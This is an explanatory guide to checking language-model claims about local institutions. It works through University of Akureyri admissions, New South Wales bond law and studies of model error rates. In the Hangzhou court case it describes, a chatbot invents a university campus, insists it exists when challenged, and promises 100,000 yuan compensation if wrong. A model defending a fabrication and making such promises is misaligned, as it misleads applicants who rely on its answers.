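# Factual errors about local institutions in language model answers, and how to check them

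## What counts as an error about a local institution

Language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions by generating text. People often ask them about local institutions, meaning universities, laws, public offices, official statuses and established practices that exist or apply only in one place. For example, they ask what a university charges, which office issues a permit, or whether the state recognises a religion. Models answer many of these questions correctly, but their false statements usually read just like true ones, and the person asking is often a newcomer who has no way to tell them apart.

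A claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A factual error is a claim that was false on the date of the answer, whatever the cause of the error. Most answers contain several claims, so a checker starts by splitting the answer into separate claims.

### Five kinds of claim

The example below is invented, but the University of Akureyri is a real public university in northern Iceland. In the example, a student from outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) wants to study there in English and asks a language model about it in December 2026.

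> *This passage was written for illustration.* The University of Akureyri has a master's programme in Polar Law, taught in English, and a bachelor's programme taught entirely in English. The ministry has accredited the master's programme. Registration costs ISK 75,000 a year, and students from outside the EEA already pay tuition on top of that. They must apply for Polar Law by 1 April. In practice the office accepts documents that arrive a few weeks late.

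| Claim | Kind | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A master's programme in Polar Law exists | Existence | True |
| Its teaching language is English | Attribute | True |
| A bachelor's programme taught entirely in English exists | Existence | False |
| The ministry accredited the master's programme | Status | False as worded |
| Registration costs ISK 75,000 a year | Attribute | False: ISK 100,000 |
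| Non-EEA students already pay tuition | Attribute | False before autumn 2027 |
| Their Polar Law deadline is 1 April | Procedure | False: 1 March |
| The office accepts late documents | Practice | No published record settles it |

An existence claim is a claim that something exists. For example, it would be an error to claim that the University of Akureyri has a bachelor's programme taught entirely in English, because the university lists certain master's programmes as the only ones it teaches that way. An attribute claim is about a property of something that does exist, such as its fee or teaching language. A status claim is about a standing that an authority confers, such as accreditation. According to Eurydice's *Higher education*, the Icelandic chapter of a European Commission guide to national school systems, the ministry accredits institutions and academic fields, and a university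 with an accredited field then accredits its own programmes within it. A programme may therefore be in good standing even if it is wrong to write that the ministry accredited it.

Procedure claims cover where, when and how to apply. Practice claims describe what offices actually do and are the hardest to check. According to the university's page *Information regarding applications*, a non-EEA application to Polar Law is invalid if the supporting documents have not arrived by 15 March. Only staff and past applicants can tell whether staff ever make exceptions.

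Checking an answer claim by claim misses omissions. Polar Law takes applications only every other year, according to the university's *All teaching in polar law is conducted in English*. The composed answer leaves this out, which could delay a reader by a year but doesn't make any claim in the table false. A checker should note omissions separately.

### How a model produces an answer

A closed-book answer comes from training alone. The model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training has adjusted billions of numbers inside the model so that these predictions resemble the training text. The model does not look up the fee in a table. If the training text often gave the Akureyri fee, the right figure may get the highest probability. If it rarely did, another plausible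 figure will, in an otherwise identical sentence. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which is to produce a plausible continuation rather than a true one.

For a search-assisted answer, the system first retrieves web pages or documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then generates its reply token by token, just as it does without search. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but if the fact is still missing, the model replies in the same manner as it would without search. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a mathematical analysis, shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text had none. The analysis also applies to models that search.

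An answer's wording is only a weak guide to whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test in which five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but unhedged answers need checking too. The questions came from general and specialist quizzes, not from local administration, and the models' instructions to be concise may have suppressed some hedging.

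Results in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a confident error can come from a model whose internal state already contained a warning, which the reader never sees. The paper covers ten small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the first word of each reply, it compares the model's score for the likeliest opening of an answer with its score for the likeliest opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. These percentages can't be carried over to questions about Icelandic fees, because an obscure question is not the same as an unanswerable one.

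### Five kinds of error

For a checker, asking where a false claim came from is more useful than asking whether it is a hallucination, because each origin leaves different evidence and calls for a different record. People also use the word "hallucination" in different ways, and many apply it to any false answer. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with its input. On their definition, a model that repeats an old fee from its training text has not hallucinated, though the student still gets the wrong fee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the word to plausible falsehoods in general. The writer Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, considers the term nearly worthless now that people use it for every imperfect summary.

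An invention is a claim with no source behind it. The bachelor's programme in the composed answer would be an example. An empty web search is weak evidence that something does not exist, so the checker needs a complete list that would have to include it, such as the university's full catalogue. Bang and colleagues tested for invention by asking 13 models about animals, products and other things that do not exist. Llama 3.1 405B treated them as real in about 7% of cases, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) in 42% and Mistral 7B in 86%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the rates of current models.

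A transfer error is a false claim about a local institution that is true somewhere else. The other Nordic countries all introduced tuition fees for non-EEA students before Iceland did, as Iceland Review reported in *Overseas Applications to University of Iceland Decline* (2026), so a model that relies on information about Sweden or Denmark will say that these students already pay tuition in Iceland. The claim can also come from another university in the same country. The University of Iceland, in Reykjavík, charges applicants from outside the EEA and its partner states ISK 20,000 (about EUR 145) to process an application, according to its page *University fees*, while the University of Akureyri charges EUR 50. A checker can show that a claim is false from the local record alone, but also needs the record of the other place to show that the error is a transfer.

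Vague questions probably make this more likely. Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with its key name removed, so that a question about the chief Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. Only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. If a question about "the registration fee" names no university, a model could likewise answer without saying which one it assumed.

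An outdated fact is one that used to be true, such as the ISK 75,000 fee, which appears in an earlier version of the official text. Checkers can identify such errors by looking for a record that gives the dates of its amendments.

An over-general statement is true of most cases, or of a neighbouring case, but false of the one in question. The accreditation claim is an example. The 1 April deadline seems to be another, because the university's *Applications* page gives that date for non-EEA applicants to every programme except Polar Law, whose deadline is 1 March. To catch this kind of error, the checker needs to read the whole rule, including exceptions listed further down. But the Polar Law page still lists an old deadline of 1 April 2025, so the wrong date could equally be an outdated fact. The checker can't tell which from a closed-book answer, and should record "cause undetermined" in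 the notes.

A model can misread a retrieved page only when it answers with the help of search. The University of Iceland's fee page first gives 2027–2028 as the start of tuition for students from outside the EEA, then repeats a few lines later that they must pay, without giving the year. A model that receives only the later passage will report the fees as already in force. The false tuition claim in the composed answer could be either a transfer or a misreading, and a cited link would help the checker decide which. The checker needs the page as it stood when the model retrieved it, which means saving a copy at once.

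Some errors fit none of these headings well because the model accurately reports a page that is itself wrong. The course directory Abroadly lists programmes at Akureyri at "$75,000/yr", apparently the old fee in króna with a dollar sign added. By the University of Iceland's conversion, ISK 75,000 is about EUR 550. Willison describes a similar case from December 2024, when Google's AI summary announced a sequel to the film *Encanto* after drawing on a fan-fiction site. Such claims are still factual errors, and the checker should record the source as faulty and then consult the official record.

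### Places and languages with little text

A lower-resource place is one about which little text is available to train on or retrieve, whatever its language. A lower-resource language is one with little text available to train on. The two often occur together, but not always. St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic with a few thousand inhabitants, is a lower-resource place whose language is English. Edinburgh is well documented, but a question about it in Scottish Gaelic is in a lower-resource language.

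Good English therefore does not prevent these errors by itself. University College Dublin describes a study in which participants in Ireland and India used GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, to look for LGBTQIA+ elected representatives in their countries. The model produced names of politicians who do not exist. The account includes no comparison with a larger English-speaking country, so it does not establish that thin coverage of Ireland was the cause. To separate the effects of language and coverage, a checker has to vary one at a time, by asking about the same place in two languages or about two places in the same language.

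### Choosing the official record

An official record is the document or register that settles a claim. To find it, a checker identifies who has the power to make the claim true, then finds that body's text as it stood on the date in question. This is a better rule than "look at the official website," which is not precise enough.

For example, during 2026 the University of Akureyri's website gave two different figures for its fee. The page *Information regarding applications* listed ISK 75,000, rising to ISK 86,250 after 4 July, while the page *Registration fee* listed ISK 100,000, rising to ISK 115,000 after the same date. Both pages are official and in English. Each is also internally consistent, since the late fee is 15% higher on both, so you can't find the error by rereading the old page.

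The correct fee is the one set by the responsible body, even if a web page lists another. Under Article 24 of Iceland's act on public universities, parliament fixes the limit and the university's council chooses the amount. The University of Akureyri's *Updated regulations on the fee schedule of the UNAK* (2026) reports that in November 2025 parliament authorised fees of up to ISK 100,000, and that on 29 January 2026 the council raised the fee from ISK 75,000 to ISK 100,000 for the academic year 2026–27. Article 2 of the council's fee regulations, which the University of Akureyri (2020) keeps online with their amendments, contains the new figure, so ISK 100,000 is the correct answer for that year. The correct answer depends on the year as well as the deciding body, so a model that gave ISK 75,000 for 2025–26 was right.

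A checker can find the correct document and still take the wrong figure from it. The figure 75,000 appears twice in the University of Akureyri regulations, once as the current fee for students who first register in the spring semester and once in an appendix about 2014–2015. An older English PDF of the regulations still gives ISK 75,000 as the main fee. It is recognizable as older because the list of amendments in its heading stops at 2024. The Icelandic text, *Reglur um gjaldskrá Háskólans á Akureyri* (2020), includes a further amendment of June 2026 that is missing from the English web version, last updated in February. The yearly library fee for outside borrowers is ISK 3,000 in the Icelandic text and ISK 2,500 in the English. Where the versions differ, the checker should compare the amendment lists and use the later text, whatever its language.

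An institution may also have a power that it does not yet use. *Lög um breytingu á lögum um opinbera háskóla* (2026), an act of the Icelandic parliament, added tuition for certain foreign students to the fees public universities may charge, with effect from 1 July 2026. The universities do not start charging it until autumn 2027, but a checker who read only the statute would conclude that these students have paid tuition since summer 2026.

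The institution named in a question is often not the one that decides the matter. The University of Akureyri describes the residence permit that students from outside the EEA need, but the Directorate of Immigration decides on it, so a claim about permits should be checked against the Directorate's record. If the Directorate's own pages conflict, its notice *Increase in application fees and elimination of the service fee* (2025) gives precedence to the prices on its official fees page.

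Registers need checking too, because most of them only record what another body did. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, has an AI helper that draws only on the regulator's own website. *A warning for students about AI from the OfS* (Ratcliffe, 2026) points out that the register on that site lists University College London as gaining the use of "university" by royal charter in 1826, although it received no charter that year. A search-assisted answer could quote that entry accurately and still be wrong, because the authoritative record of a charter is the charter itself.

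## Checking claims about universities and their programmes

When checking an answer about a degree programme, a checker should first confirm that the university exists and may award degrees, then that the programme is in the current catalogue and open for the year in question. The fee, deadline and entry rule should come last because they matter only if the programme passes those checks. Working in this order also helps the checker avoid the common mistake of confirming one plausible detail and taking it as a sign that the rest is right.

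### From the institution down to the fee

The national register of recognised institutions, which a ministry or an accreditation agency usually keeps, is the record to check for whether a university may award degrees. The university's own website isn't enough, because anyone can put up a website. Two international databases help a checker who doesn't know the country, though the national register takes precedence over both. The World Higher Education Database, which the International Association of Universities maintains, lists institutions that national authorities recognise. The Database of External Quality Assurance Results (DEQAR) collects reports by European quality agencies, some on whole institutions and some on single programmes. Agencies upload these reports voluntarily, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a university lacks accreditation.

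If the register entry lists the university's web address, the checker should start there rather than from a link in the model's answer. This avoids most confusion with agents' sites and universities with similar names.

The university's own catalogue for the year in question is the authoritative record of a programme. Some countries also have national directories. *Wissenschaftlich arbeiten in Zeiten von KI*, an article on the German careers site abi.de, points readers to two of them. The Hochschulkompass, run by the association of German university heads, covers state and state-recognised institutions, and the federal employment agency's Studiensuche shows which institution offers which programme. These directories are a quick way to find a programme, but the catalogue takes precedence if they differ from it.

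To find out whether a programme is open, the checker needs the page that tells applicants how to apply for a particular intake. A catalogue entry is not enough, because universities pause intakes, move programmes to another campus or change the teaching language, and may leave the old description online.

Fees, deadlines and entry rules must come from the admissions cycle the applicant will enter, which is often not the current academic year. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that US colleges frequently change their requirements and deadlines without central notice. A checker should therefore date every result and repeat the check shortly before the application is submitted.

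### One programme, step by step

The master's programme in Polar Law at the University of Akureyri is a good test of this procedure, because Iceland has fewer than ten universities and not much guidance for foreign applicants. Suppose a student from outside the EEA asks in December 2026 about joining the next intake.

| Claim | Record that settles it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The university may award the degree | The ministry's accreditation of the institution and the academic field | The ministry does not accredit single programmes |
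| The programme exists, in English | The university's Polar Law page and its list of programmes taught in English | The list covers certain master's programmes only |
| It admits students in the year in question | The Polar Law page | Intake every other year |
| The deadline is 1 March | The university's *Applications* page | The Polar Law page still shows an old date |
| The registration fee | The university council's fee regulations, in Icelandic | The amount belongs to one academic year |
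| Tuition for non-EEA students | The act on public universities, with the universities' start date | The power to charge came before the charge |

The Polar Law page does not give the year of the next intake. It still shows a 2025 deadline, and if the programme admitted students that year, the next intake is in autumn 2027 and the deadline is 1 March 2027. The student should ask the admissions office to confirm this, because it is inferred from an old date.

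If the inference is right, this student will enrol a year after the period that the ISK 100,000 registration fee covers, so the checker has to look for the council's decision on 2027–28. The student would also arrive just as tuition for non-EEA students begins. A checker who looked only at the current year would correctly mark as false the claim that non-EEA students already pay tuition, but would leave the student with the wrong budget.

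### Where programme claims usually fail

Invented programmes are hard to spot when every part of the name is real. For example, a model might list a "Bachelor of Polar Law, taught in English" at Akureyri (a name made up for illustration). A web search confirms the university, the subject and the teaching language, so the error only shows when the reader looks up the exact title and level in the catalogue.

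*SmartCourse* (2025) describes the same failure with individual courses. The system advises undergraduates on what to take next and gives the model the student's transcript and degree plan, but the model still occasionally suggested courses that were irrelevant to the degree or missing from the official course list. The paper attributes this to the lack of an explicit filter. A checker can filter by hand by comparing each suggested course with the list.

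A discontinued programme leaves more traces than an invented one. Staff profiles and graduates' CVs mention it, and the university may keep its page online for students who have yet to finish. These sources show that the programme existed, but not that new students can apply. If the title appears in an older catalogue but not in the current one, the checker can record the error as outdated information rather than an invention.

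When two universities have similar names, every detail in an answer may be correct but belong to the wrong one. Newcastle University, for example, is in England, and the University of Newcastle is in Australia. A model that confuses them can give the other university's fee for a degree, in the wrong currency. The checker should match the city and country against the register before looking at any programme.

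Recruitment agents and course directories often repeat a university's catalogue text, sometimes with old or garbled figures, as in the directory that gives Akureyri's fee in dollars instead of krónur. Models may rely on such pages because the original is hard for software to read. Axelerant (2026), a digital agency, audited UK university websites and found that 45% put course fees in tabs, PDFs or parts of the page that load only in a browser. It adds that AI assistants answer anyway, often from a third-party site. The agency has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but a checker can easily see whether a cited link leads to the university.

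A chatbot on the university's own site can also be wrong, so its answers don't replace the catalogue. *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (The Markup, 2026) reports complaints from community college students that their colleges' chatbots often give inaccurate answers.

### The invented campus in Hangzhou

On 29 June 2025, a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, the chatbot said that the campus did exist and that the user would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the university's website, and the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a People's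 Court Daily report printed in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and cites the court's own notice of 29 December. Some readers date it to January 2026 because of press coverage that month.

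On the promised compensation, the court held that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a binding declaration. It held that the promise did not bind the company either, because the company had not used the chatbot to convey any intention to pay compensation and had never indicated that it would stand by the chatbot's output. The court also found that social convention and business practice gave Liang no reasonable ground to rely on a randomly generated promise.

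The court then had to decide whether the company was liable for the false information itself. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, partly because a general chatbot has no specific use against which to set a quality standard, and its provider has limited ability to foresee or control what it generates. This meant that Liang had to show fault. Chinese rules require providers to take steps to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct. The court found no fault, since the company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and used common technical measures such as retrieval.

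Liang also failed to prove any loss. Liang claimed that the false information had led to a missed chance to apply and to extra costs, but produced no evidence of either, and the court found that the information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. An applicant who can document a missed deadline could get a different outcome, but would still have to prove fault. CTILS likewise treats cases with actual harm as an open question.

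A checker needed only the university's admissions page to settle the facts. Challenging the chatbot just produced the same claim again, and its later admission was poor evidence because the same system had just generated a worthless promise.

### How many applicants ask, and how far they trust the answers

In November 2025, UCAS, the United Kingdom's shared admissions service for undergraduates, surveyed its registered users online, including people who had not yet applied, current applicants and first-year students. *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (UCAS, 2026) reports that 48% of the 3,840 respondents who use AI had used it to explore options in higher education. On that base, the share of all respondents is a little over 40%, although the report's introduction describes it as nearly half of everyone surveyed. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero,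 2026) reports on a US survey of more than 5,000 high school students, about half of whom used AI to help choose a college.

Official records can answer many of the British students' questions. Richards reports in *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* that 52% of those who used AI for this purpose looked up entry requirements and 61% compared universities. One respondent asked for a table of five universities showing whether each course was accredited.

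Among the AI users, 57% trusted AI to give helpful information, but only 10% trusted it with important decisions. Of the 1,675 who had used it to research higher education, 8% would drop a university from their shortlist after a negative AI answer, compared with 48% after a bad open day. Forty-three percent looked first at university websites, and 13% at chatbots.

In the same survey, 73% of AI users said they had at some point received incorrect information from AI. The question covered any topic and any length of time, so the figure is not an error rate for university information. It also counts only errors that people noticed. One respondent described getting the wrong grade requirements for a course and then finding the right ones on the university's website, but an applicant who never checked would have answered "no" or "unsure".

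### What the tests have measured

The most direct test of study-abroad answers comes from ApplyBoard, a company that sells such advice and handles applications for international students. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, by two of its employees, Daitx and Amar (2025), uses questions from the company's advising work on visas, admissions, programme choice, scholarships and deadlines. They put the questions to 14 models or model settings, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer frontier models have since replaced all of these.

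The test graded each answer as correct, partial or wrong. For stable matters, such as the usual documents for a study permit, answers were graded on whether they stayed on topic and covered the essentials. An answer that left out proof of funds was partial, and one that left out the passport was wrong. For rules that change or differ by country, a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) compared the answer with a dated set of government pages, university requirements and ApplyBoard's own articles. GPT-5 and o4-mini were in the top group for accuracy. The paper presents the accuracy results in a chart and doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't work out how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

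The paper also gives each model a "hallucination" score, from 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.37 for the open-weight GPT-OSS 20b. GPT-5 scored 0.27. The score combines three measures: whether claims can be traced to the question and the references, how directly the answer addresses the question, and how many small units of the answer the references contradict or fail to support. For every model, the published score is within 0.03 of a plain average of the shortfalls on these measures, so about a third of it reflects digression. A true statement also raises the score if ApplyBoard's references don't contain it. GPT-5's score therefore does not mean that 27% of its claims were false.

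The unit-by-unit measure is closer to what a checker wants. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.13 on it and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.35, where lower is better. GPT-5 improved from 0.16 to 0.13 when it generated reasoning steps before answering, but its score for keeping claims traceable to the references got worse, from 0.67 to 0.60. When two measures of support move in opposite directions, a ranking of models depends heavily on which one the tester prefers. Daitx and Amar identify a recurrent failure that checkers should look for, in which a model adds one or two plausible items to a correct list of requirements.

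Independent tests are scarcer and measure other things. For *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？*, Li, Zhou and Zhao (2025) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua posed as a candidate and asked several AI tools to recommend universities. Only two of the nine recommended institutions overlapped. The tools were inconsistent, but all their recommendations could still be real and reasonable. A parent in Shanxi told the reporters about a clearer error. A score of 590 had corresponded to about 10,000th place the year before, but the AI tool put it between 5,000th and 6,000th. Chinese universities admit students largely by this rank, so the mistake could lead a family to aim too high.

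*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a study from India, asked three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) to recommend universities and master's programmes for 360 invented students from 40 countries. Between 52% and 80% of the more than 25,000 recommendations were for institutions in the United States or the United Kingdom. Llama recommended the widest range, with 481 universities in 58 countries. A student from a country with a small university system may therefore get no answer about local universities, and checking individual claims would not reveal the omission.

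None of these tests measures how often a model names a programme that does not exist, and a published figure is hard to find. The Indian study comes closest, because every recommendation in it names a university and a programme. But the researchers used a larger model to sort the programme names into five broad subject areas and did not look them up in catalogues, so an invented programme with a plausible name would have been scored like a real one. Their prompts are public, so anyone could rerun them on a current model and check a sample of the programmes against the universities' catalogues.

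## Checking claims about laws, regulations and local practice

A model's answer about the law often includes a citation, such as "section 175 of the Residential Tenancies Act 2010". Checking only whether the law exists misses most errors, because models usually cite a real law and get the provision, the date or the rule itself wrong. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a study of automatic citation checks, lists outdated rules, rules from the wrong legal system and faulty reasoning alongside invented references. It concludes that a citation missing from a dense enough database is probably fabricated, but that such a check overlooks many errors and its result can't be used as an error rate.

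### The order of the check

1. Which jurisdiction governs the matter? It may be the country, a state or a municipality. In Australia, for example, the main employment act is federal, but each state has its own tenancy law.
2. Does the cited law exist? The checker looks for its full title and number in that jurisdiction's official statute database.
3. Does the cited provision support the claim? This means reading the provision itself, with any definitions it relies on.
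4. Was it in force on the date in question? Parliaments pass laws that start months later, and databases keep repealed laws online.
5. Does a lower rule or an exemption change the result? An act may leave a deadline to a regulation or treat some people differently.
6. Does the office follow the text in practice? The statute can't settle this, so the checker has to ask staff, an advice service or people who have recently dealt with the office.

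The checker should record separate results for the rule and the citation, because a model can state the right rule and cite the wrong section. If an answer relies on the law of the wrong place, the checker should find the law of the right place and check the answer again against that, since the two places may have the same rule.

The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. A citation can be real and accurately quoted and still fail this test.

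A checker cannot mark every legal claim true or false. Mik (2024) points out in *Caveat Lector* that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a landlord in New South Wales can claim the cost of repairing damage except for "fair wear and tear", and lawyers could disagree about whether a faded carpet counts as fair wear and tear. A checker can confirm that the exception exists, but should record a claim about the carpet as open to dispute.

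### A tenant's deposit in New South Wales

Suppose one of three tenants in a privately rented Sydney flat moves out in December 2026 and asks a model how to get back the deposit, which Australians call a bond.

> *This passage was written for illustration.* Your landlord has to return your bond within 21 days after the tenancy ends, under section 175 of the Residential Tenancies Act 2010 (NSW). The bond can't have been more than four weeks' rent. You can claim it online yourself. A landlord who disputes your claim must apply to the tribunal within 14 days or lose any right to the money. You can transfer the bond to your next flat anywhere in New South Wales.

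| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The state's tenancy act applies | The act, sections 7–12 | True for an ordinary private tenancy |
| The landlord must return the bond within 21 days | Sections 162–168 | False |
| Section 175 sets that deadline | Section 175 | False: it covers tribunal orders |
| The limit is four weeks' rent | Section 159 | True |
| One co-tenant can claim alone | Sections 163–164, then the agency | Act and practice differ |
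| After 14 days the landlord has no right to the money | Sections 164, 168 and 175 | False |
| Tenants can transfer a bond anywhere in the state | Government notices | False in August 2026; check again |

Tenancy law is state law, so the text to check against is in the state's own database. In New South Wales, the NSW legislation copy of the *Residential Tenancies Act 2010 No 42* (2010) opens with a status page that a checker should read before any section. In a file downloaded on 12 December 2025, this page dates the version from 15 August 2025 "to date", states that all the provisions shown have commenced, lists two amending acts that had not yet commenced, and includes a certificate that the text is correct. "To date" means only up to the day of the download, so a checker who reopens the same file in December 2026 will be reading a version that is a year old.

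The cited section exists, but it covers the tribunal's power to order payment of a bond. The act's sections on bonds contain no 21-day deadline, because the landlord isn't supposed to hold the money. Section 162 requires the landlord to deposit it with the Secretary, in practice the state agency NSW Fair Trading. When the tenancy ends, either side can claim it. If one side claims without the other's consent, the Secretary notifies the other side and pays the claim unless someone reports within 14 days that the matter is before the tribunal or a court.

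The 21 days probably come from California, where section 1950.5 of the Civil Code gives landlords that long to return a deposit. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses the California rule as an example. The study put the same tenant's question to models for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, asking how long a landlord can "hold onto" a deposit. That wording is wrong for Sydney, and a model that accepts it will look for a deadline that doesn't exist.

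The claim about 14 days is close to official guidance. According to NSW Government's *Dealing with bond disputes for tenants*, a landlord who disputes a claim must apply to the tribunal within 14 days and inform Fair Trading. But under the act, missing the deadline only means that the Secretary can pay the tenant. Section 175 lets the tribunal make an order whether or not the Secretary has paid, so a landlord may still be able to recover the money afterwards.

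Section 175 leaves the landlord's time limit for that to the regulations, and a checker can easily open the wrong regulation. NSW legislation's *Residential Tenancies Regulation 2010* (2010) has been repealed but is still online, with the same certificate of correctness as the act. Tenants' Union of NSW's *Bond*, a factsheet for renters, refers to a 2019 regulation instead. A factsheet can also be out of date, so the checker should confirm on the database that the 2019 regulation is still in force.

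Exemptions can also affect whether a claim is correct. The limit of four weeks' rent is right for this tenant but would be over-general in an answer to a public housing tenant. For public housing, the state calculates the bond from the market rent and caps it at $1,400, according to the NSW Government's *Public housing rental bonds*.

The old file from December 2025 shows why the date matters. It lists two acts as not yet commenced, one of which reforms the rules on domestic violence. NSW Government's *Changes to rental laws*, a timeline of the state's reforms, gives 21 September 2026 as the start of its new domestic violence protections. They include a power for the tribunal to decide each co-tenant's share of a bond, and to divide it equally if there is no evidence of who paid what. A checker with the old file could mark a correct description of this power as invented, while someone who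 relied on news of the act's passage could treat the power as available months too early. A start date also doesn't show which tenancies a rule covers. For example, the May 2025 rules on ending a tenancy apply to leases signed before then.

The last claim in the composed answer depends on place as well as date. The timeline gives 10 August 2026 as the start of the scheme for transferring bonds and mentions no local limits. However, the announcement, NSW Government's *Parramatta, Central Coast & Penrith to lead Smart Rental Bonds rollout*, limits the first phase to people moving into or within those three council areas. The government expected to include the whole state by the end of 2026, but a checker needs to confirm that it has. The scheme had already started later than the government expected in an earlier release, *A better, fairer system for renters*. Neighbouring Victoria has its own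 scheme, which began on 1 July 2026 and costs renters $25, according to Premier of Victoria's *The Dreaded Double Bond Is Gone* (2026). A model could easily give Victoria's start date to a tenant in Sydney.

### Where the act and the office differ

The act allows the tenant to follow the composed answer's advice and claim the bond alone. Under section 164, "a landlord or a tenant" can claim all or part of a bond without the consent of the other parties, including the other tenants.

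The agency's procedure gives a role to a "principal tenant", whom the act's sections on bond claims don't mention. NSW Government's *Getting your bond back at the end of a tenancy* tells the principal tenant of a shared home to submit or answer the claim for everyone and then distribute the refund. Tenants' Union of NSW's *Rental Bond Kit* confirms the practice, noting that Fair Trading may ask to deal with a "primary tenant" in a shared tenancy.

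The agency may be acting lawfully, because the act lets an agent claim for a tenant and section 157A allows the Secretary to set conditions for using the online service. But a tenant who has read only the act would not expect the money to go to a former flatmate. If the flatmate keeps it, a former co-tenant can apply to the tribunal under section 175.

A checker should record both that the act permits a separate claim and that the agency normally works through one tenant. The government page uses "should" to describe this practice, but the union writes only that the agency "may ask", so it is unclear whether a co-tenant can insist on claiming alone. Fair Trading's staff could answer that, and the union's advisers could say whether recent cases match the staff's answer. The checker should note the date of each reply, because an office can change its practice without a new law.

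### What lawyers found in 900 answers

In the study by Curran and colleagues, lawyers looked up the provisions that models cited, much as in the check above. The researchers rewrote 100 posts from Reddit's legal advice forum as short scenarios, with 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They removed anything that identified the original place, then asked the models about each scenario as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Using the same practical problem in each place is fairer than comparing similar statutes, because every place divides its law differently. Comparative lawyers call this approach functionalism.

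The models were late 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced several times. Each had to answer the question, cite a provision and summarise it. The researchers ran every question ten times and kept the most frequent response, which gave 900 answers to judge.

Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, compared each summary with the provision. They called an error minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, for example if the citation was off by one subsection, and major otherwise. Both lawyers judged 201 of the answers that cited a law, and their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.66 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

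| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law cited | Error rate | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The differences between cities are too large to put down to chance when the results for all three models are combined. For each model separately, the evidence for these differences is clearer for major errors than for errors overall.

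These rates depend on how answers that cited no law are counted. The prompt gave models the option of answering that no written law applied, and the published rates count all such answers as not wrong. Gemini answered this way 75 times out of 300 and Claude once. Leaving these answers out raises the error rates to 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney. It also moves Gemini from second most accurate, with 53% of its answers wrong, to least accurate, with 71% wrong.

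Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. In the rest of the wrong answers, the law was real, but it did not contain the cited provision or the summary was wrong. In one Sydney answer, the model cited a sentencing provision for the rule that a court can issue an arrest warrant for a defendant who fails to appear, but the provision is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole.

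The error rate was highest for the state tenancy act from the worked example. Models cited it 32 times for Sydney, and every one of those answers contained an error. They cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act 33 times, and 39% of those answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that models may have seen more text about federal law, but they did not test this. A national error rate for Australia would hide this difference, so a checker should be especially careful with state law.

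The paper's table of results by legal issue has the headings for minor and major errors swapped. The row for housing in Sydney appears to show 46 minor errors and 13 major ones, but its major error rate of 0.613 only fits if 46 of the 75 answers had major errors.

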